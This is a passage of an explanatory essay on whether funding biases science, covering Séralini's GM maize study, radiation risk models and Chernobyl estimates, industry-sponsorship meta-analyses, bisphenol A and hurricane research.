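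The strain of rat Séralini used gets tumours even more often than that. In *Incidences of selected lesions in control female Harlan Sprague-Dawley rats*, Brix, Nyska and colleagues (2005) found that 71% of untreated females of this strain, from the same supplier, had one common type of benign breast tumour in two-year studies for the US National Toxicology Program. At that rate, a group of ten would have eight or more affected rats 41% of the time, so on average between three and four of nine groups would reach eight. In Séralini's study five did, and five or more would do so by chance more than a quarter of the time.

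Séralini's case is stronger when the treated females are pooled. Of the 90, 72 (80%) had tumours, compared with five of the ten controls. If the treatments had no effect, a gap at least this large in the controls' favour would still occur about 5% of the time. On its own, that would be a reason to repeat the experiment with more animals. But the team had examined 34 organs and measured 56 other things, so it was bound to find some differences this large by chance, and the gap would mostly have closed if two more control rats had developed tumours.

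Séralini and colleagues objected to comparisons with rats in earlier studies, arguing that pesticides or GM crops in the feed might have caused the tumours considered spontaneous. But their own control rats ate carefully checked feed and half of them still got breast tumours, which undermines this argument. The team also said it had designed the study to test general toxicity, not cancer, and that ten animals per group are enough for the blood and urine tests this requires. That describes the plan fairly, but Séralini had presented the tumours to the press as the main finding.

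He told the MPs that he would have liked 50 rats per group but lacked the money. He also said that nobody could do statistics on groups of ten, and his critics were making much the same point. Money was only part of the problem, because the same 200 rats would have filled four groups of 50, enough to compare one diet with a control diet in both sexes. He chose instead to test nine treatments, with too few rats to test any of them properly.

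The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) dismissed the study within weeks. Its *Final review of the Séralini et al. (2012a) publication* (2012) reports that food-safety and health agencies in Germany, Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands also found that the data did not support the conclusions. The German agency and two French ones ran their own calculations on the published numbers. EFSA had approved NK603 in 2003, so it had a reputation to defend, and Séralini accused most of his critics of ties to industry. But anyone can check the objection about group size using the paper and school mathematics.

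### Monsanto and the retraction

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor, Wallace Hayes, found no fraud or incorrect data but judged the results inconclusive. Members of Séralini's team complain in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* that the reasons for the retraction were already known when they submitted the paper. They have a point, because journals usually retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and many published studies are inconclusive. The team refused to accept the decision, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013).

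In June 2014 *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper. Supporters took this as vindication, but the editor responsible wrote that republishing it implied no judgement on its content. He wanted scientists to be able to debate its methods openly.

Lawsuits over Roundup later forced Monsanto to release internal documents, which show that the company had helped organise the complaints. David Saltmiras, a Monsanto toxicologist, listed among his achievements helping outside experts publish letters against the study and using his relationship with the journal's editor. Hayes had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto in 2012, shortly before the paper appeared. He told the *New York Times* in 2017 that he was not under contract when he retracted it and that Monsanto played no role in the decision.

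Whatever Hayes's motives were, the retraction is poor evidence against the study. An editor with financial ties to the maker of the maize should have left the decision to someone else, and readers should have known who had encouraged the letters. But the small number of rats in each group was a weakness regardless of Monsanto's campaign, and the national agencies had published the same criticisms a year before the retraction.

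### Feeding the maize again

Governments took the question seriously enough to pay for better experiments. *Effets à long terme des OGM* (Meunier, 2013), another Inf'OGM article, reports that the European Commission budgeted €3 million for a two-year cancer study of NK603, and France budgeted €2.5 million for research on long-term effects. These calls for proposals led to the projects G-TwYST and GMO90+. A third project, GRACE, had started a few months before Séralini's paper came out and tested a different GM maize, MON810, which makes its own insecticide.

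| Project | Public funder and approximate budget | Maize | Longest feeding trial | Harm found from the maize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | European Union, €6 million for the whole project | MON810 | 1 year | none |
| G-TwYST | European Union, €3 million | NK603, sprayed and unsprayed | 2 years | none |
| GMO90+ | France, €2.5 million | MON810 and NK603 | 6 months | none |

G-TwYST is the most important of the three because it tested the same maize as Séralini, NK603, for the same length of time. Its cancer study used 50 rats of each sex per group, on a budget slightly smaller than Séralini's. Groups of that size should have shown a doubling or tripling of tumours if NK603 caused one. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reported no adverse effects.

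GMO90+ is useful because it found no harm, although its funder, the French state, had reason to prefer the opposite result. In 2012 the state had banned farmers from growing MON810, and a finding of harm would have justified the ban. But the study lasted only six months, too short to test a claim about tumours that mostly appeared after a year and a half.

None of these projects repeated Séralini's experiment exactly. They all used Wistar rats, which live longer and get fewer tumours than his strain. He had told the MPs that it would be ridiculous to look for chronic disease in animals that resist it. But Wistar rats do get tumours, and an increase is easier to see when untreated animals have few. More importantly, the projects fed rats the maize but did not put Roundup in their water, so they settled the question about NK603 but not the one about the weedkiller.

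Séralini's funding was a good reason to read the study closely, as Monsanto's was for the 90-day test. But his critics did not need to argue about the supermarkets' backing, because the study's weakness was in its methods and would have been just as serious if INRA had paid for it. The funding also doesn't explain why the groups were so small, since backers who wanted a convincing case against GM maize would have been better served by a design that could provide one.

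### Weedkiller studies on both sides

The safety of glyphosate is still in dispute. *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides* (Landrigan and Belpoggi, 2018) describes the main disagreement. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, called glyphosate a probable human carcinogen in 2015, while EFSA found no evidence that it causes cancer. Belpoggi worked at the Ramazzini Institute, a non-profit cancer research centre in Bologna that was then raising money from the public for a large study of its own.

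The institute first published a 13-week trial, described in *The Ramazzini Institute 13-week study on glyphosate-based herbicides at human-equivalent dose* (Panzacchi, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2018). The institute released its long-term results in June 2025. The researchers gave rats glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers, at three doses, from before birth until the age of two. They reported more tumours in many organs and some early deaths from leukaemia. The backers included Italian cooperatives and the Heartland Health Research Alliance, an American group that sponsors research on harm from herbicides.

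This study had the same sort of funding as Séralini's but a much better design, with about 50 rats of each sex in every group. Dismissing both studies because of who paid for them would miss that difference. However, this one compared nine combinations of substance and dose across two sexes and dozens of organs, so some groups will have extra tumours by chance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also decided in 2012 not to rely on the institute's earlier findings of leukaemia and lymphoma, after government pathologists re-examined some of its slides and disagreed with the diagnoses. Outside pathologists could check the glyphosate slides in the same way, and another laboratory could repeat the experiment.

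The Bologna study also does not support Séralini's claim about tap water. A rat drinks roughly a tenth of its weight in water a day, so the lowest daily dose in his experiment was about 100,000 times smaller than the lowest dose in Bologna.

A few months later, a journal retracted a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The review had become one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, and Séralini's team had cited it too. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) describes an internal email, released in 2017, in which a Monsanto employee proposed to save money on a new paper "by us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

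Martin van den Berg, an editor of the journal, retracted the review in late 2025. In his notice, which Nestle (2026) quotes, he wrote that the authors may also have taken undisclosed payment from Monsanto. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the authors had thanked the company's scientists in the paper for their contributions. They had thanked them for help with exposure assessments and discussions, but not for writing the text.

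Hidden authorship does not make a conclusion false, any more than activist money does. Van den Berg also faulted the review for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies to rule out cancer although other studies existed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (July 2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and a large group of fellow toxicologists called for the journal to reinstate the review. The EPA told The New Lede that its next assessment of glyphosate would not use the review, and that it had considered more than 6,000 other studies (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

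Séralini's journal retracted his paper after 14 months. The Monsanto review stood for 25 years, including eight after the email became public. Séralini's editor received complaints almost at once, some made with Monsanto's help. Van den Berg says nobody complained to him directly about the review until July 2025, when two academics, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked for a retraction.

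## Did funding inflate the estimated dangers of radiation and nuclear power?

Governments could check Séralini's claim about GM maize by feeding the maize to more rats. Testing whether a very small dose of radiation causes any cancer is much harder, because a study would need millions of people. Regulators therefore assume an answer, and critics say the scientists who first recommended that assumption exaggerated the danger to win research money. The letters these critics cite are closer to an admission of that motive than anything in the Climategate emails.

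### A straight line down to zero

Studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have shown that large doses of radiation cause cancer. The linear no-threshold model extends that finding to smaller doses by assuming that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, and that only a dose of zero carries none. A common estimate is that one sievert, the unit of dose, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from cancer. The average American receives about 3 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources.

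The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the effect of a low dose is hard to detect among cancer deaths from other causes. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood). If the linear model is right, a dose of 10 millisieverts raises that to 20.05%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow roughly ten million exposed people and ten million unexposed people until they died. At 100 millisieverts, 100,000 in each group would be enough. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could hide the effect or imitate it.

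The data are therefore consistent with other possibilities. Cells repair damaged DNA, so there might be a threshold below which radiation does no harm. Some researchers believe in hormesis, the idea that small doses are good for people. Small doses might also do more harm per unit than large ones.

### The geneticists' letters

In June 1956 a panel of geneticists at the US National Academy of Sciences recommended dropping the assumption that radiation is safe below some threshold dose. The panel was concerned with inherited mutations, but other committees soon applied the same reasoning to cancer. Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts who studies hormesis, has spent more than a decade attacking the panel's decision. His 2014 paper, *The Genetics Panel of the NAS BEAR I Committee (1956)*, argued that self-interest led some of the panel's members to exaggerate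 the risk.

His main evidence is an exchange of letters from 1957, which Adams (2014) quotes in *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56*. Milislav Demerec, who had sat on the panel, told his fellow geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky that he had trouble keeping a straight face when people talked about the tremendous dangers of radiation. Dobzhansky replied that they both cared about their science and, to help it along, were "willing to stretch a point when necessary". He thought the public scare was useful, partly because it might bring in money that genetics would not otherwise get. But he warned against going too far, because absurd overstatements tend to backfire.

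This is good evidence that the motive existed and that at least one eminent geneticist was comfortable with it. It is weaker evidence about the panel's recommendation, because the two men were writing a year later and Demerec was complaining about exaggeration. The idea that no dose is safe is also older than the funding that supposedly rewarded it. *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, a 2026 article about the Indian geneticist, reports that he presented fruit fly experiments showing no safe dose in 1939, six years before the first atomic bomb and therefore before any public fear of fallout.

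Adams, a former naval engineer officer who campaigns for nuclear power, suspects the Rockefeller Foundation as well. The foundation paid for the Academy's study, and its fortune came from oil, which competes with nuclear energy. Warren Weaver, the panel's chairman, ran the foundation's science programme, and at least four of the panel's members had received its grants. Those ties could have made the geneticists reluctant to contradict Weaver, but Adams presents no document showing that anyone at the foundation asked for a frightening answer.

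The argument about oil money could also be made against Calabrese. *LNTgate* (Calabrese, 2017) discloses that the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose and response, though not that commentary. ExxonMobil descends from Standard Oil, which made the Rockefellers rich. Both funders could save money if regulators relaxed the limits on radiation or chemicals.

The commentary also makes a more serious accusation than self-interest. Weaver had asked the panel's geneticists to estimate how much genetic damage a given dose would do to the US population. Calabrese says nine sent in estimates, but the panel's paper in *Science* mentioned only six. James Crow, who collated the estimates, had left out three, which by Calabrese's analysis were the lowest. Crow had warned Weaver that the range was so wide that readers would "not have any confidence in them at all".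 The paper implied that the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 100, but Calabrese puts the true factor at 750.

Jan Beyea disputes nearly all of this in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* (2017). Beyea, a physicist formerly of the National Audubon Society, an environmental group, reviewed the scientific literature of the time and found that it overwhelmingly favoured a linear response for mutations. He also found that the studies that didn't fit more often suggested greater harm at low doses than smaller harm. He concluded that the panel had not suppressed any calculations. Calabrese has rejected an earlier version of Beyea's criticism and still wants a misconduct investigation. *Science* declined to act. According to Calabrese's account in Atomic Insights' *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science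 Magazine's “final” answer*, the journal's reasons included that everyone involved had died and that records from the 1950s were poor.

If Calabrese is right about the three missing estimates, the panel clearly reported selectively and hid how little it knew. But the geneticists disagreed about the amount of damage, so publishing all nine estimates would not have revealed a safe dose. The case for the linear model also no longer depends on those estimates. *The linear no-threshold theory* (Beyea 2016) points out that fruit-fly data stopped mattering in the 1960s, when better data from mice became available. The modern model relies on data from large groups of exposed people, including 125,000 atomic-bomb survivors and several hundred thousand radiation workers.

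### Three hundred thousand nuclear workers

The best recent test is INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States whose employers recorded their radiation doses for decades, mostly with badges. In the *BMJ* in 2023, David Richardson and colleagues reported on 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray of radiation, with a 90% confidence interval of 27 to 77%. A gray is equivalent to a sievert for the gamma rays that most of the workers received, so the rate was about 5% higher among workers who had accumulated 100 millisieverts.

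Richardson and colleagues found that cancer risk per unit of dose was about twice as high when they looked only at doses below 100 milligrays as it was across the full range. If the linear model exaggerated the danger of small doses, it should have been lower. The margin of error is wide, so the risk per unit may be the same at all doses, but the result doesn't support a threshold near 100 milligrays. Below about 20 milligrays, the estimate is too uncertain to exclude zero effect. The team lacked smoking histories for most of the workers, though leaving out lung cancer made little difference to the results.

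The project's backers have included the US Department of Energy and the French nuclear companies Areva and EDF. All three would presumably have preferred a finding that low doses are harmless, so funding is a poor explanation for the result.

Other data are more comforting. In Kerala, in southern India, sand containing thorium exposes some villagers to several times the usual natural radiation. A 2009 study of about 70,000 residents found no increase in cancer with dose. But its 95% confidence interval includes increases of up to 46% per gray, so it overlaps with the INWORKS range. *The linear no-threshold theory* argues that even the figures for atomic-bomb survivors suggest a threshold. The linear model may be wrong at a few millisieverts, where nobody has enough data, but it has held up reasonably well at the doses researchers can study.

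### The review ordered in 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model, which the order said lacked a "sound scientific basis", and to consider fixed limits instead. The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, so the administration had reason to want a less strict model. So did the companies the NRC licenses, whose fees provide nearly all of its budget.

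The NRC kept the linear model anyway. In the rule it proposed in July 2026, it called the model the most appropriate basis for protection and said that no alternative was ready for use. It also refused to base its cancer limits on a threshold, citing the conclusion of a 2020 analysis that any threshold would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. In 2021 the agency had rejected petitions to adopt hormesis for lack of convincing evidence.

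But the NRC proposed to drop the requirement, known as ALARA, that exposures be "as low as reasonably achievable". *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Energy Department had already dropped it for its own reactors without a public consultation. The dose limits would mostly stay the same. Below them, companies would take specified precautions at specified doses, and could refuse further protection that cost too much. The NRC suggests a cut-off of $5,200 per person-rem (a hundredth of a sievert to one person). At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that is about $10 million for each death prevented. This calculation makes sense only if small doses carry a risk.

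The NRC says that companies and inspectors have come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible", at great expense. It may be right, but it estimates that the entire rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency confirmed the science and then weakened the protection based on it. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that Trump's order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules. By September, the NRC was planning to publish this one on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

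### From 4,000 deaths to 985,000

The linear model also lies behind most estimates of how many people the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, will eventually kill. These differ by a factor of nearly 250, and at first sight they line up neatly with their sponsors' views on nuclear power:

| Estimate | Sponsor | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, 2005 | UN agencies, led by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and three governments | up to 4,000 | about 600,000 of the most exposed people |
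| Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | the World Health Organization's cancer agency | 16,000 (range 6,700–38,000) | Europe, up to 2065 |
| TORCH, 2006 | Rebecca Harms, a Green member of the European Parliament | 30,000–60,000 | the whole world |
| Greenpeace, 2006 | Greenpeace | 93,000 from cancer | a projection from Belarusian cancer statistics |
| Yablokov and colleagues, 2009 | written by a co-founder of Greenpeace in Russia and two Belarusian scientists | 985,000 | the whole world, all causes, up to 2004 |

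TORCH, by Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, is the easiest to reproduce. It used a collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, which the UN's scientific committee on radiation had published in 1988. Collective dose is the average dose multiplied by the number of people who received it. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, this gives 30,000 deaths. Doubling the risk gives the upper figure.

The Forum's 4,000 came from calculations that the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues published in 1996. They expected about 2,200 deaths among 200,000 clean-up workers with an average dose of 100 millisieverts, 160 among 135,000 evacuees, and 1,600 among 270,000 people living in the most contaminated areas. These groups' doses add up to roughly 35,000 person-sieverts, so the calculation implies a risk of about 11% per sievert, which is higher than either risk TORCH used. Applying it to all 600,000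 person-sieverts would give about 68,000 deaths, more than the Greens' highest figure.

The UN's estimate is lower than TORCH's because it counts fewer people. The same 1996 calculations gave another 5,000 deaths among 6.8 million people in less contaminated areas, but the Forum left these out of its September 2005 press release and presented 4,000 as the likely total for the accident. The omission made the accident look less deadly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency exists partly to promote nuclear power. In 2006, Cardis and colleagues extended the count to all of Europe, using newer dose estimates, and estimated 16,000 deaths.

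Whether to count everyone exposed is debatable. About half the 600,000 person-sieverts fell on Europeans outside the Soviet Union, who each received well under a year's worth of natural radiation. If the linear model holds at such doses, the radiation will cause deaths among them too, though no study could detect these among the many millions of Europeans who will die of cancer anyway. The UN's radiation committee decided in its 2008 report not to project deaths at low doses because it found the uncertainties unacceptable. A sponsor who wants a large or small estimate can therefore get one honestly by choosing whom to include.

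The last two estimates in the table depart from this method. Greenpeace based its figure of 93,000 on trends in Belarusian cancer records instead of the standard risk figures. It also used differences in death rates between regions to claim that about 200,000 people had already died in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine between 1990 and 2004. Alexei Yablokov and his co-authors similarly attributed the higher death rates in contaminated regions to fallout. They arrived at some 212,000 deaths in those three countries, then extended the result to the rest of the world.

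But death rates there rose sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, for reasons unrelated to radiation. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about seven years between 1987 and 1994. Regions also differed in poverty, drinking and age, and any difference the analysts failed to remove would appear as an effect of Chernobyl. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, 985,000 deaths would require nearly 20 million person-sieverts, about 33 times the UN committee's figure. The New York Academy of Sciences, which published the book in English, later said that it had neither commissioned the work nor validated its claims.

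The official bodies have also underestimated the danger. In 1991 an international project led by the atomic energy agency reported no health disorders directly attributable to radiation. The following year, doctors in Belarus described a steep rise in thyroid cancer among children. Several Western specialists doubted them at first, but the doctors were right. Thousands of people who were children at the time have since developed the disease, though most have survived it.

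### Fourteen weeks in 2011

In December 2011 Joseph Mangano and Janette Sherman reported that about 14,000 Americans might already have died because of that March's nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. Mangano directs the Radiation and Public Health Project, a small American group that opposes nuclear power and depends on donations. Sherman had edited the English version of Yablokov's book.

Mangano and Sherman used the weekly death counts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected from large cities. In the 14 weeks after the fallout arrived, 119 cities recorded 4.46% more deaths than in the same weeks of 2010. In the 14 weeks before that, the increase over the previous year had been 2.34%. They treated 2.34% as normal growth and the remaining 2.12% as excess. They then applied the 2.12% to the roughly 660,000 deaths that occur nationwide in 14 weeks and got 13,983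 excess deaths.

The death estimate depends on that 2.34%, which came from a single winter. If growth in those weeks had been 4%, the same method would have given about 3,000 deaths. Flu alone can make this much difference, since it kills about 12,000 Americans in a mild season and over 50,000 in a bad one. The city counts were also provisional and were organized by the week officials filed the death certificate, so late filing could move deaths from one period to the other.

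The problem is plainer in an earlier version of the claim, from June 2011, when Mangano and Sherman reported a 35% rise in infant deaths in eight cities in the north-western United States and northern California. They compared 37 deaths in the four weeks before the fallout (9.25 a week) with 125 in the ten weeks after it (12.5 a week). Michael Moyer of *Scientific American* added the earlier weeks of 2011 to the comparison, and the rise disappeared. Nationally, infant deaths fell from 24,586 in 2010 to 23,985 in 2011. These annual totals show no sign of a brief increase in spring, but they can't rule one out.

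The linear model offers a further check, and its low estimate here counts against the view that it is a tool of alarmists. The UN's radiation committee put the average dose outside Japan at less than 0.01 millisieverts in the first year. Multiplying that by 310 million Americans and a 5% risk of death per sievert gives at most about 155 deaths, spread over several decades.

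## Is bias toward alarm as well documented as industry's bias toward reassurance?

In the disputes over GM crops and radiation, each side pointed to the other's funders. But one suspicious funder is weak evidence of whether funding biases research in general. Testing that requires comparing many studies by funder. Researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons for company funding in medicine since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They have barely begun to do the same for funding from governments and campaign groups.

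### What the counts show for company money

The biggest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which together covered more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of manufacturer-sponsored ones would.

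That bias is real but moderate, and it concerns whether products work. The review included only four papers on whether they are safe. Its estimate from those was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether company studies play down side effects.

The tobacco figures are far more extreme. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors who did not know who had written the articles judged their quality. Of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After allowing for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds of that conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with such ties. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even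 the low end is very large. The gap is presumably so much wider than in drug trials because a review article gives its author a lot of room for judgement.

In *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (2011), Diels, Cunha and colleagues classified 94 articles on the health risks and nutritional value of GM food. All 41 with an industry author favoured the product, compared with 39 of the other 53. Funding by itself made no detectable difference, but that test could show very little, because only 45 articles declared their funding and only six of those had money from a company with a stake in the result. These results aren't evidence that GM food is dangerous, since about three-quarters of the articles without industry authors were favourable too.

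Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, did the most to explain where such a gap comes from. They studied crops that make their own insecticide, and separated articles on whether the crop controls the pest from articles on whether it will go on doing so as insects evolve resistance. They could establish the presence or absence of a company tie, through either an author's job or the funding, for 579 articles. The shares below are the articles whose results suited the seed companies:

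| Question studied | No company tie | Company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Does the crop control the pest? | 57 of 105 (54%) | 81 of 117 (69%) |
| Will the control last? | 69 of 245 (28%) | 42 of 112 (38%) |
| Both together | 126 of 350 (36%) | 123 of 229 (54%) |

Researchers with company ties got more favourable answers to both questions. They also worked more on pest control, the question that usually has a favourable answer. It was the subject of about half their articles, compared with 30% of other researchers' articles. If they had divided their work between the questions as the others did, about 47% of their articles would have been favourable instead of 54%. The choice of question therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 18-point gap between the groups, and something else accounts for the other 11.

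Causation could even run the other way, with a study's results affecting whether a company appears on the paper. Guillemaud and colleagues point out that a company may prefer not to be named as a funder when the results are unfavorable to it, and that academics may invite company scientists to join a paper because the results are favorable.

### How a sponsor gets a favourable result

In the Cochrane review, company trials surprisingly did as well as other trials on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). So the bias must come from something those checks don't measure.

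Bias can enter through the choice of comparison. A new painkiller will beat an old one if the trial gives the old one at half the usual dose, and even a perfectly run trial will then report a true but useless result. Bias can also enter through the choice of what to publish. A company that runs ten trials of a drug can send journals only the five with the most favorable results, and no check of those five would reveal the bias.

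*Negative pressure wound therapy*, an article on a treatment that uses suction to help wounds heal, lists suspected effects of sponsorship, including poorly chosen comparisons, selective analysis, and limits on publishing or sharing data. One manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials of the treatment. The article concludes that the data are too limited to tell how much this sponsorship mattered.

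Companies often keep the data as well. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with company funding. In 123 of them only company employees analysed the results, and only five made the data available without further hurdles. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Trials analysed only by company staff also had favourable results slightly more often than the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

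Diels and colleagues describe technology agreements that have let seed companies forbid research on their seeds even after the seeds go on sale. Drug companies lack this control, since a drug patent doesn't stop anyone from testing the drug.

Bias can also enter when a paper is written. Companies sometimes draft an article and find academics to sign it, as a Monsanto employee's email described for the retracted Roundup review. Even without a ghostwriter, a paper's conclusions can fail to match its results. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83).

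Industry-funded studies don't always report the larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal experiments on whether cholesterol-lowering drugs protect arteries. Studies without company money reported bigger benefits, although company-sponsored ones were somewhat more likely to draw a favourable conclusion (18 of 19, against 21 of 28). A company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal experiments mislead it, while an academic with a striking result gets a better paper. The academics here seem to have leaned toward striking results even though they had no product to sell.

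### When a gap doesn't show who is biased

Accusations of alarmism are hard to test by comparing studies by funder, because a gap between the two groups' results looks the same whether company scientists are hiding a danger or academics are inventing one.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, shows how hard this question can be to settle. The chemical imitates the hormone oestrogen. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, reviewed 115 studies of low doses in living animals. *Trouble in the House of Plastic* (2005), a post on the public health blog Effect Measure, quotes the counts. Effects were reported in 94 of the 104 government-funded studies and none of the 11 industry-funded ones, a difference too large to be due to chance.

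Vom Saal and Hughes blamed flaws in the industry studies. Some had used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen. Others had ignored their positive controls, which are animals given a substance known to have an effect. If those animals don't respond, the experiment couldn't have detected an effect from the chemical being tested. But vom Saal wasn't neutral either, since he had raised the alarm about low doses of the chemical in 1997.

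Hengstler, Foth and colleagues (2011), in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, argued that published research can be biased toward alarm. They wrote for a committee of the German Society of Toxicology, and two of the nine worked for drug companies. They said that university studies tend to use few animals and measure many things without adjusting for chance findings, and that journals prefer to publish positive results. Going with the majority of studies would therefore overstate the danger, even if everyone involved were honest.

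A good example was a study from vom Saal's laboratory, which reported enlarged prostates in mice exposed before birth, using seven animals per dose. Two other teams used more animals and could not reproduce the result. One of the large studies that regulators relied on used 28 animals per group and found no harm at low doses. The same objection, that too few animals were used, discredited Séralini's rat experiment.

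Regulators disagreed for years about the safety of bisphenol A. Between 2009 and 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration dismissed seven of eight low-dose studies that *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* later included in its review, for reasons such as too few animals or poorly described methods. All eight had reported harm. But in 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake to a level about 250,000 times lower than the one the German committee had defended, mainly because of effects on immune cells in mice. Germany's risk agency thought this was much too low and proposed a level about 250 times lower than the committee's.

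On balance, that supports the academics' general conclusion. Hengstler and colleagues were probably right that many individual positive results were flukes, but wrong that the old limit was adequate. In hindsight, the 11 industry studies that reported no effects look worse than the 94 studies that did report them. But reaching that conclusion took nearly two decades of further work, and nobody could have reached it from the 2005 funding table alone.

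### Eighty-two papers on hurricanes

*Conflicts of Interest, Funding Support, and Author Affiliation in Peer-Reviewed Research* (Weinkle, Glover and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying this method to climate science. Jessica Weinkle had told the Senate in 2023 that conflicts of interest kept extreme emissions scenarios in use. To look for evidence, she worked with David Resnik, a research ethics specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, and four others. They recorded the funding, author affiliations and findings of 82 articles, published between 1994 and 2023, on whether climate change affects the physical features of hurricanes.

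None of the 331 authors had disclosed a conflict of interest, so the team could not test whether conflicts were associated with particular findings. In other fields, such as the biosciences, about 17% to 33% of disclosures report a conflict. Reviewers objected that climate scientists have fewer commercial ties than clinical researchers. Weinkle, in *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research*, accepts that but says the true number of conflicts can't be zero, given how closely hurricane researchers work with insurers and catastrophe-modeling firms. She is probably right, although a missing disclosure doesn't show whether a paper is biased or in which direction. She attributes the missing disclosures mostly to confusion about the rules and says she doesn't think they are malicious.

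An early version of the study, posted online before review, also found that papers funded by non-governmental organisations were more likely to conclude that climate change affects hurricanes, which seemed to support the critics of climate science. But only nine papers had such funding, and seven of them shared an author. The analysis therefore mostly compared one scientist's results with everyone else's, and that scientist's methods or opinions could explain the difference just as well as the funding. Reviewers pointed this out, and the team dropped the result.

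The published version's abstract lists three predictors of an article's content, none of them a type of funding. Articles from 2016 or later had 17 times the odds of finding a link between climate change and hurricanes. Those odds rose by 8% with each extra point of the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. The third predictor applied to policy recommendations rather than findings. Articles whose first author worked for a government had about five times the odds of making one.

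The rise after 2016 could reflect better data and a stronger signal, or a change in what scientists expected to see, and the study can't separate these explanations. The link with impact factor fits what Harlos and colleagues found in marine biology and what Patrick Brown said about writing for *Nature*. If the odds rise 8% with each point of impact factor, a journal ten points higher would have roughly double the odds.

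Websites still carry the finding that its own authors withdrew, so anyone who searches for evidence that activist funding corrupts climate science is likely to find it. The Western Journal's *Rigged* presents it as a sign of alarmism. It also treats all 331 authors as having hidden conflicts of interest, when the study shows only that none reported any. America Needs Fatima's *A Storm Brews over Credibility of Climate Studies* and *NGO Funding Promotes Climate Change and Corrupts Science*, a repost by tucoschild, repeat the claim about non-governmental money.

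### Bias in a good cause

Researchers can lean toward alarm even when no sponsor wants them to. In 2010 the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison introduced the term "white hat bias" for distorting information to serve ends that seem righteous. They checked how later papers described two studies of sugary drinks and body weight. According to the American Beverage Association's *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*, fewer than a third of those papers reported the overall findings accurately, and more than two-thirds exaggerated the evidence that drinking less would reduce weight.

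The association lobbies for drinks makers, so it had an interest in spreading this news, and Allison himself had taken money from food and drinks companies. Anyone can check the count, however. A bigger limitation is that Cope and Allison measured how researchers describe other people's results. They did not show that the researchers' own experiments were biased, and they did not compare funders.

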